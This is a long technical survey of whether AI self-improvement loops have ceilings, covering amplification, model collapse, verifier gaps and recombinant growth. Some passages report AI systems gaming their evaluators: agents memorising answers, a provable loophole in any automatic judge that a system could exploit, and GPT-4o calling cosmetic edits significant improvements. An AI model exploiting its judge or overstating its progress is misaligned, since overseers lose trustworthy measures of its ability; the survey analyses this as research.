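A system that improves its reasoning also has to decide how to improve it, how to make that decision, and so on. Economists met the same regress when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes time and effort. If a person can't work out the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that she can work out the best procedure for choosing an action, or the best procedure for choosing that procedure. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) treats the regress as a search for a fixed point.

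In his example, a person can take $100, or she can take an option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She can see the number, so in principle she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know which option pays more. She can choose at once or calculate first. She may also be unsure whether her calculator can handle the problem, which gives her further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about those too. Lipman looks for a set of options O such that

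O = D(U(O)),

where U(O) is her uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives all the options open to her in view of that uncertainty, including every available way to reduce it. Such a set leaves out no way of deciding.

Adding levels one at a time, from actions to procedures for choosing actions to procedures for choosing those procedures, generally does not reach a fixed point, even after infinitely many levels. A procedure can begin with a calculation from the first level, continue with one from the second, and so on without end, so it belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite ordinals, which number the steps after all the finite ones, and proves that the set of actions and procedures eventually stops growing. His proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty one calculation can draw on. Without this limit,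 the possible calculations always outnumber the states meant to describe the uncertainty, and no fixed point exists.

The theorem shows that a theorist can assume, without contradiction, that a limited reasoner picks whatever looks best to her from a complete set of options. She may still pick badly because her view of the options may be badly wrong. The proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and the theorist works through the infinite sequence so the reasoner doesn't have to. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. His fixed point is a complete set of ways to decide, and it implies nothing about how good the best of them is.

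### People who consult copies of themselves

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the problem of capability amplification, which is to use a policy A (here, any rule for responding to inputs) to build a better policy A⁺, typically by using A many times. Suppose A can't say whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but can answer simpler questions about how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar). Someone who asks these questions and combines the answers will conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. Developers could then use A⁺ to help train a faster and better policy, amplify that one, and repeat.

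A related idea is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. If H(q, M) is the person's answer to question q with the help of machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

M(q) = H(q, M)

for every q. It is a fixed point of the rule that replaces a machine with a person using that machine. A finite version starts with a person who has no help, then lets another consult copies of that person, and so on. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, seven levels already involve 1,111,111 people.

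Christiano argued that under simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. No computer could calculate it in full, but it has a short definition. The process can never do anything this fixed point cannot, however often it repeats, so here the fixed point is also a ceiling. Its height depends on whether people can break every hard problem into pieces small enough for one person to handle.

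An obstruction is a reason why repeated amplification might not be able to improve a policy beyond some point. Christiano defined it as a division of policies into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never gives one as good as any in the higher group. In his example, a person's brain encodes a random function. Someone reads out a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and the person replies with a zero or a one. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can never discover the person's reply to a string of more than N digits. This doesn't matter if the replies are noise, but it could matter a great deal if they contain information about how to make accurate predictions.

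Another of Christiano's examples is closer to ordinary reasoning. Many copies of a person who has never seen calculus, each working for one day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. If no copy can understand the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many copies who can still write correct sentences about it. Christiano thought this would be hard.

Paul Christiano wanted an amplification method without obstructions, so that a chain of improvements could lead from a policy that does nothing to every policy in the chosen class. Computers are an encouraging precedent because a very simple machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Reasoning might have a similar threshold, above which any strategy is reachable. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning,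 or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. A team of clerks could run any program by hand, but this wouldn't help them find a good one or recognise why it works. Universal search can also reach every program in principle, but it takes too much computation to be useful. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly that he sees no concrete set-up in which all the parts of the scheme work together, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty tends to make others worse. Whether the threshold exists is still an open question.

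### A threshold for self-description

In the 1940s John von Neumann observed that machines that build other machines usually build something simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have offspring as complex as they are, and evolution can produce more complex ones. He concluded that there must be a minimum number of parts below which each generation is simpler than the last, and above which complexity can be maintained or grow. A simple rule with this behaviour is T(c) = 2c − 10, where c is a machine's complexity and T(c) is the complexity of the machine it builds. A machine of complexity 10 builds another of complexity 10, but starting from 9 the next three generations have complexity 8, 6 and 2, and starting from 11 they have 12, 14 and 18.

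Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs the other two in order. The tape describes these three parts but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a description of itself that it can simulate, evaluate and change. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which states that for any mechanical rule f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). This makes it possible to write a program that uses its own source code. The theorem also implies that no mechanical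 rewriting rule can change what every program computes, because each rule leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. But it gives no reason to expect an improvement loop to end up at such a program.

The preprint gives proofs of two results about the formal model. The first is that a system with the right kind of self-description can reach any program through a finite series of changes. The second is that a self-contained system needs such a description to direct changes to every part of itself. The programs it can reach include worse ones, however, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better performance. The claim that such a threshold governs language models is still a hypothesis.

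They argue that current models have not been shown to cross this threshold. There is no established evidence that a deployed model can read and control its own weights, which are far too large to fit in its context window. Systems may still improve a great deal without full access, as Tam and colleagues' agents did when only the harness changed. It is unclear whether the training code and data that produce the weights would count as an adequate description. If they do, the threshold may be much easier to reach than the size of the weights suggests.

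### Models that revise their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested what happens when language models repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of six models began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared convergence, meaning that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. One version of the task set no goal, another told the model to make itself happier, and a third told it to make itself better, leaving the model to decide what "better" meant. Each model did each version three times, for a total of 54 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared convergence.

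| Model | No goal | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All models | 15 of 18 (83%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |

Stroganov concludes that the choice of model matters more than the task. This fits the two Claude models, which always stopped, and GPT-4o, which almost never did. But the other four models together stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal and in only 1 of 12 when told to improve, so the task made a large difference to some of them. Each model had only three runs per task, so these rates are rough.

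Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model never declared convergence. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new. In round 50, for example, the model changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement.

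To check whether such edits affected the model's answers, Stroganov sampled 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and generated answers to the same question with the old and new prompts. GPT-4o then judged each pair in both orders, without being told which answer came from which prompt. In all 20 cases, which answer it preferred changed when the order was swapped. The prompt's text never reached a fixed point, but as far as this test could detect, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Whether a loop has converged can therefore depend on whether the state x is the text or the behaviour it produces.

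Other models failed to settle in different ways. In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro repeatedly described itself as a gardener (rounds 5, 11, 15 and 20) and as a weaver (rounds 10, 14 and 19). The cycle was loose, because the wording changed each time. GPT-5.1 may have made itself worse. When it judged its own revisions in the improvement task, it preferred the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer answer in 3. Claude Opus preferred the newer answer in 7 of 10, but most of those wins came from its first revision.

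None of these results establishes a limit on capability. A model that declares convergence has decided to stop, and if it stops after two rounds, it may have failed to think of the next improvement. The weights and tools stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show what further training or a different harness would achieve. It also had no external measure of performance, unlike experiments that score self-modifying agents on benchmarks. The models' own tests were a poor substitute. In 631 notes and explanations from the improvement task, no model considered that an apparent gain might be due to chance.

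## Information and verification as limits on self-improvement

In Stroganov's experiment, the models had only their own opinion to tell them whether a revised prompt was better. A common argument holds that a loop in this position can't learn anything new, however good its update rule is:

1. After it starts, a closed loop receives nothing from outside.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
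3. So everything the loop will ever contain about the world was already in its starting state.
4. So the loop cannot learn anything new, and its performance has a ceiling.

The second step is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(M; D), is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about M. If a system calculates Y from D and has no other access to M, then

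I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D).

Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only that the result is even. A supercomputer that analyses this clue for a year still has only a one in three chance of naming the number. Likewise, a language model can't deduce last night's winning lottery numbers if its data contain no information about the draw.

The first three steps are sound for a closed loop, but few loops are closed in practice. The last step also assumes that learning something new always means gaining information about the world.

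### Models trained on their own output

The best-known evidence for the argument is model collapse. From about 2023, researchers who trained generative models on the output of earlier models found that rare events disappeared and distortions grew over successive generations. Experiments that kept the original data and added the new output to it could avoid the damage. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) attributes the difference to the update rules.

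They first consider perfect copying. If a successor R trains on unlimited samples from a model Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's output, which R can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. D is never negative and is zero when R = Q, so the best possible student of Q is an exact copy. Every model is therefore a fixed point of this rule, and self-imitation has no tendency to improve anything.

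Zenil and colleagues' result for imperfect copying rests on narrow assumptions. The set of possible answers is finite, and each generation draws N answers from the current model, with no filtering and no outside data. The next model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in that sample. They measure diversity by V, the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ, and show that each generation multiplies V by 1 − 1/N on average. For a question with two equally likely answers, V starts at 0.5. If N is 100, its expected value is about 0.18 after 100 generations and 0.003 after 500.

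With a fixed N, the loop ends with the model always giving the same answer to a question, and chance decides which answer that is. A model that starts out right 70% of the time has a 70% chance of ending up always right and a 30% chance of ending up always wrong. Across many such questions, its average accuracy stays at about 70%, but its answers to each question no longer vary.

Even a little outside data can prevent this. Suppose each generation mixes some data from the true distribution with the current model's output, and ignore sampling noise. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and both the error and the outside share keep shrinking towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. In Zenil and colleagues' model, the error shrinks to zero as long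 as the sum of the shares is infinite, so they reject the stronger claim that the share of outside data must stay above some minimum.

### Consequences of known rules

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero (2018) is the standard counterexample to the last step of the argument. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays games against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the games' results. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

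AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without using human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think the usual measures of information fail to capture what it learned. By those measures, the trained network contains almost nothing beyond the rules of the game and the learning algorithm, which are both short to write down. But the measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could work out perfect play from the rules at once. A real player doesn't know the consequences of the rules until something has calculated them.

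Zenil and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a coin. The boxes fully determine where the coin is, and naming the right one takes 10 bits. Someone who opens half of them has an even chance of finding the coin and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise she halves the possibilities and gains 1 bit, so her average gain is 5.5 bits. Searching further gives her more information but never changes the contents of the boxes, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

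Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a reasoner with limited computation can extract from data. A data set can be described by a model that predicts it and a list of corrections for whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that makes this total description shortest, among the models the reasoner has enough computation to run. The corrections correspond to what looks random to the reasoner.

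Even data generated by very short programs can differ in how much information goes into the model and how much goes into the corrections. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but a reasoner who doesn't know its secret starting value can't predict its output, so almost all the information goes into the corrections and epiplexity is low. Conway's Game of Life also has short rules, which switch the cells of a grid on and off. A reasoner who can't simulate every step can still learn that certain shapes recur and move in predictable ways, and this knowledge goes into the model. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a limited learner can extract more structure from data than the program that generated it contains.

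This favors closed loops that search for reasoning strategies, because the rules a system already has often determine whether a strategy works. The pairing trick follows from arithmetic, so a system could discover it without observing the world. But which strategies are worth having depends on which problems come up, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, and that depends partly on the world. Epiplexity doesn't show which strategies are worth having either, because, as Finzi and colleagues stress, it measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task.

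### Opening the loop

The first premise, that no information enters from outside, is false for many systems called self-improving. Yang and colleagues describe three ways a model can get its own training data: selecting from existing text, acting in an environment and observing the results, and generating examples from what it already contains. Only the third brings in no outside information, and an outside check on the generated examples adds some even there.

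Some outside checks, such as experiments, bring in information about the world. A proof checker adds no such information, since the validity of a proof follows from the axioms and rules, but it can reject an invalid step however confident the model is. A test suite can do some of both, by rejecting faulty code and measuring how fast a program runs on a particular machine.

A verdict of right or wrong carries one bit of information if both verdicts are equally likely, and less otherwise. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, each verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average, so gaining one bit takes around 680 attempts. An outside judge may therefore be of little use when problems are much too hard or much too easy for the model.

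Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's title that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis", their term for any process that builds explicit hypotheses or programs and tests them, even inside a neural network. They say that Fable and Astra, two models from leading AI developers, are no longer purely statistical, and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for such synthesis. Their mathematics therefore counts against loops in which a system only imitates itself, and does not apply to most current systems.

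Self-improvement may be harder when the way of judging results also has to improve. The rules of chess determine who won, however strong the players become. But a scientist investigating something unfamiliar has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which results are measurement errors. If a system made all of these decisions based on its own beliefs, those beliefs could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

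### The generation-verification gap

A model can still improve by judging its own work if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this idea precise. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, such as the share that are correct. Let f[g] stand for the same answers after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

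gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers a question 100 times and gets 60 right, then accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 71.4% are correct, so the gap is 11.4 percentage points. The relative gap is this figure divided by the 40 points by which accuracy could have improved, or about 29%. A model that accepts answers at random has an expected gap of zero. Training the model on the accepted answers raises its accuracy by about the size of the gap if it learns to reproduce them faithfully.

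Song and colleagues measured this gap in base models that are now well out of date. Each model gave 128 answers to every question in GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judged each answer once. With nearly all methods of judging, the smallest models showed no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer errors left and those are harder to spot.

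A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a model to check. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 288 Sudoku puzzles with 4 × 4 grids, whose solutions a few lines of code could verify. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its own answers raised this to 25.8%. The three smaller models gained practically nothing from filtering. On trivia questions, all four models gained less than one percentage point.

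Repeating the process brought little further improvement. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, at a similar rate for every size. Part of the early gain in the two smaller models came from putting answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models became more reliable but lost some correct answers that they had previously found occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers.

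Majority voting, which rewards a model's most common answer to each question, can raise accuracy while reducing the share of questions the model can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70% of questions, and 20% of the time on the other 30%, where a wrong answer is more common. Its accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there. But pass@100, the share of questions it gets right at least once in 100 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 70%. The reward also can't prevent a worse outcome, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would receive the full reward.

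*The Future of Facts*, by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), complicates the finding on trivia. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, but further training usually closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

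The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to judge answers supplied by someone else, while Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. A model that recognises a fact but can't produce it gains little from filtering, since the right answer rarely appears among its attempts. It would gain much more from candidates from another source, such as a search engine.

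Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could recognise some older or less widely reported facts that they couldn't recall. They never became reliable at both recalling and recognising the lottery numbers, which were the least widely reported of the three.

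Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in models as judges. When they trained a model to replace an old answer with a new one, it switched to producing the new answer but still accepted both as correct. A self-improvement loop could have the same problem if its judge kept approving methods that the system had already replaced.

### How far a closing gap can take a system

The gap will last longer if training the solver also improves the verifier. For illustration, suppose the verifier starts one unit ahead of the solver on some scale of quality. In each round the solver closes half the remaining gap, and the verifier then rises by a fraction c of the solver's gain. With c = 0.5, the solver first gains 0.5 and the verifier 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.75. The solver then gains 0.375, and so on. If its total gain is S, the verifier's is cS, and the gap closes when S = 1 + cS. For an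 initial gap g, this gives

total gain = g / (1 − c).

With an initial gap of 1, the total gain is 1 unit for c = 0, 2 units for c = 0.5 and 10 units for c = 0.9. At c = 1 the gap never narrows, so the solver gains half a unit every round without limit. The ceiling is very sensitive to c near 1, where raising c from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20 units.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the same process in continuous time. They use U_s for the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v for its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Lower values mean that the model gives those answers a higher probability. With G = U_s − U_v, the equations are

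dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, E ≈ kG − b.

Here E is the force driving the improvement, which weakens as the gap G closes, and k and b are constants. The solver improves at a rate set by α and the verifier at a rate set by β. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the solver's total gain is the gap's initial excess over b/k, divided by 1 − β/α. The ratio β/α therefore corresponds to c.

Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The fits explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. However, they assumed from the start that α exceeds β, or equivalently that c is below 1, so the existence of a limit comes from that assumption rather than from the data. Ten rounds are also weak evidence of where a smoothly flattening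 curve will end up.

Uncertainty can also be a misleading measure of ability. After several rounds of training on MATH, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini became less uncertain but also less accurate, and an equation for uncertainty wouldn't show the drop in accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had selected wrong answers they were highly confident in and then learned from them.

They also tested adding outside help to the loop by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this raised the final accuracy of Phi-4-mini by 1.2 percentage points and that of Llama-3.2-3B by 3.4. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 got 91% on GSM8K, while both small models had already reached almost 89% through self-improvement alone, so its answers could add little. It made little difference whether the help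 came early, late or throughout, as the equations had predicted.

### Why no automatic judge is perfect

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that, in the general case, no judge of proposed improvements can be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). They treat the current system as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q, and they require the judge to always finish and return yes or no.

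Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now build q to do the following:

1. Run the judge on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the judge accepts, output 0.
3. If the judge rejects, output 1.

If the judge accepts q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the judge isn't sound. If it rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the judge isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as q does.

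The result also applies to the easier task of returning any one improvement from a list of proposals that contains at least one. No search procedure can always do this. The theorem holds even for judges that make random choices and are wrong at most a third of the time. Keeping the judge's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The proof assumes that the judge is a program, so the theorem doesn't apply to human judges, but this is no evidence that people would do better.

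Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their main theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The practical danger is that a system might learn to predict its judge and exploit the judge's mistakes, as the agents in the Quran experiment did by memorising answers. The theorem shows that some exploitable mistake always exists in the general case, but it doesn't show that a system will find it or how often it matters.

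Time limits restore the guarantee, but for a narrower score. Suppose a program gets credit only if it finishes within T steps, and the judge considers only a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The judge can then run them all. The trick in the proof no longer works, because q would have to run the whole judging procedure inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q would score 0.

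But the bounded score can rise while the real one falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that does this. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the program fast enough to get credit for one task and unable to solve another. The loss doesn't lower the bounded score because the program was already too slow to get credit for that task. After five updates, the bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

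### Progress without a guarantee

A loop doesn't need a perfect judge to make progress, and Moser and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. A judge will never wrongly approve a change if it requires a proof that each change is an improvement, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements that come without one. Most loops instead let some bad changes through.

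Suppose that of every 100 proposed changes to a system, 10 each raise its score by one point and 90 each lower it by one point. A judge that accepts 80% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones will let through 8 good and 4.5 bad on average, for a net gain of 3.5 points. If it accepted 10% of the bad changes, it would let through 9 of them on average, and the system would lose a point.

The judge has to be more accurate as good proposals become rarer. If only 1 in 100 proposals is an improvement, the first judge accepts 0.8 good changes and almost 5 bad ones per 100, so the system gets worse. To break even, it would have to accept no more than about 0.8% of the bad changes. Longer tests and fresh problems can reduce the error rate, but they require more computation. A loop may therefore stop improving while it can still find better strategies, because its judge can no longer distinguish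 them from worse ones.

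## Diminishing returns and how to tell them from a ceiling

Even an improvement loop with a perfect judge usually slows down, because the better its current strategy is, the fewer proposals can beat it. But gains can shrink with every attempt and still add up to an unlimited total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit although its terms approach zero, so a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the loop is approaching a ceiling.

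### The best of many draws

Suppose the quality of each proposed strategy is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and the loop keeps the best strategy so far. How the best quality grows with the number of draws depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly better strategies become rarer.

In a bounded case, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The n draws divide this interval into n + 1 gaps. By symmetry the gaps have the same average length, so the expected quality of the best draw is n/(n + 1).

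With an exponential tail, quality has no upper limit, but the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x), so each extra unit of quality makes a strategy about 2.7 times rarer. The nth draw is the best so far with probability 1/n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. An exponential tail also has the same shape from any point onward, so a draw that beats the record beats it by 1 on average, however high the record is. The nth draw therefore adds 1/n on average, and the expected best is

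1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

A heavy tail makes excellent strategies less rare. Suppose quality follows a Pareto distribution with index 2, so that it starts at 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². On average, a draw that beats the record is twice as good as the record, and the expected best of n draws is about 1.77 × √n.

| Draws | Bounded (uniform) | Exponential | Heavy-tailed (Pareto, index 2) |
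|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.8 | 177.2 |

The columns use different scales, so only the trend down each one matters. Returns per draw diminish in all three. The thousandth draw adds about 0.000001 on average in the bounded case, 0.001 in the exponential case and 0.028 in the heavy-tailed case. But only the bounded search has a ceiling. Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 to the best result in the exponential case and multiplies it by about 3.2 in the heavy-tailed case.

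Even without a ceiling, further gains may be impractical. In the exponential case, doubling the best value from 9.8 to 19.6 would take about 180 million draws, up from 10,000.

A theorem in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by Charles Jones (2022), implies that after K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw sets a record is about 1/K. The rarity of improvements is therefore not evidence about whether there is a ceiling. If the attempts in the Quran experiment had been independent draws, a run that had already made 30 attempts would have had a two in three chance of finding no improvement in the next 15 and stopping, whether or not it was near a ceiling.

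The sizes of the improvements are more informative. On average, successive records get smaller in the bounded case, stay the same size in the exponential case and get larger in the heavy-tailed case. But 10,000 draws produce only about ten records, which is very little data for estimating the shape of a tail.

### Recombination

Real loops can combine strategies they have already found, so they don't draw blindly from a fixed distribution, and each success adds to the supply of candidates. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are viable, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. The next three rounds add 109, 288 and 1,332 ideas.

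But the last of those rounds requires 133,200 tests. A laboratory that could run only 5,000 tests a round would add about 50 ideas each time, no matter how many pairs were waiting. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in generating new ideas than in processing them into a usable form.

Jones combined this idea with the model of repeated draws. Suppose a cookbook contains every recipe that can be made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2^N recipes. If the quality of each recipe is a draw from the exponential distribution above, the expected best is

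ln(2^N) + 0.58 ≈ 0.69N + 0.58.

The best recipe's value is 7.5 with 10 ingredients, 14.4 with 20 and 28.3 with 40. Each new ingredient adds 0.69, so returns to ingredients are constant even though each extra recipe adds less than the last. If the number of ingredients, N, grows by a fixed percentage each year, the best recipe eventually improves by about the same percentage. The result is weaker for thinner tails. If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x²), the best recipe's value grows with the square root of N, so its yearly growth rate is half that of N.

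Applied to a self-improving system, the argument that recombination keeps progress steady has four premises:

1. The system can combine any set of its strategies into a candidate.
2. The quality of each candidate is an independent draw.
3. The distribution has no upper limit.
4. The system can evaluate all the candidates.

Many combinations are useless. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof, hearing an early version of this argument, asked whether most were like "chicken ice cream". A low success rate alone is not a serious problem. If only 1% of recipes are viable, the expected best falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, and each new ingredient still adds 0.69. Whether large combinations work at all matters much more. If only pairs are viable, 100 ingredients give an expected best of 9.1 and 1,000 give 13.7. If combinations of any size are viable, 100 ingredients give about 70. For reasoning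 strategies, the restricted case seems more realistic, because a procedure that uses ten techniques at once can fail in many ways.

The independence premise is false for most strategies, since similar combinations tend to have similar quality. This reduces the effective number of draws, but it also lets a system start from good combinations and try similar ones, which can be far more efficient than drawing at random. The third premise fails for any task with a best possible performance, such as sorting with as few comparisons as possible, and recombination then only brings the system to its ceiling sooner.

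The most serious difficulty is the time needed for testing. Each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so at one second per test, testing every recipe takes about 12 days with 20 ingredients and about 35,000 years with 40. Jones assumes that researchers can keep the number of ingredients, N, growing at a constant rate despite this. If instead the total number of tests grows by a fixed percentage each year, the best result drawn from an exponential tail rises by only a fixed amount each year. If the number of tests per year is constant, the best result rises with the logarithm of time.

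A system can skip most tests if it can predict which combinations are worth trying. A predictor that rules out 999 of every 1,000 candidates without losing the best one is as useful as running a thousand times as many tests. In the exponential case this adds 6.9 units, but only once. To sustain the pace, the predictor has to keep improving. Recombination is therefore most likely to sustain progress where tests take milliseconds, as for short programs, and least likely where each test requires a long experiment.

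Jones tests his model against the history of innovation. If the tail is thin, each valuable idea is a smaller proportional improvement than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them, whereas a constant flow is enough if the tail is heavy. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the thin-tailed version. However, changes in patent law and publishing habits could account for part of the rise, and whole economies may be a poor guide to a single AI system.

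### Two curves for the same bacteria

Researchers usually look for a ceiling by fitting a curve that levels off and reading its final height, but a curve that rises slowly without limit can fit the same data. The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988, is a good test because it has run long enough to check the curves' forecasts.

Twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* grow in flasks where glucose is scarce. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against other strains. Fitness is a population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's when the two compete, so the ancestor's fitness is 1.

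In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness and t for generations, the curves were

w = 1 + 0.7007 × t/(t + 4,431) and w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950.

The first has a ceiling at about 1.70. The second is a power law, whose growth keeps slowing but never stops.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
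| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 30,000 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves differ by only a few hundredths over the first 30,000 generations, but one levels off at a ceiling while the other, a power law, keeps rising. Both fitted the data well, although the power law fitted better. A more telling test used only the early data, for instance the first 20,000 generations, to predict the rest. The power law was accurate, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement.

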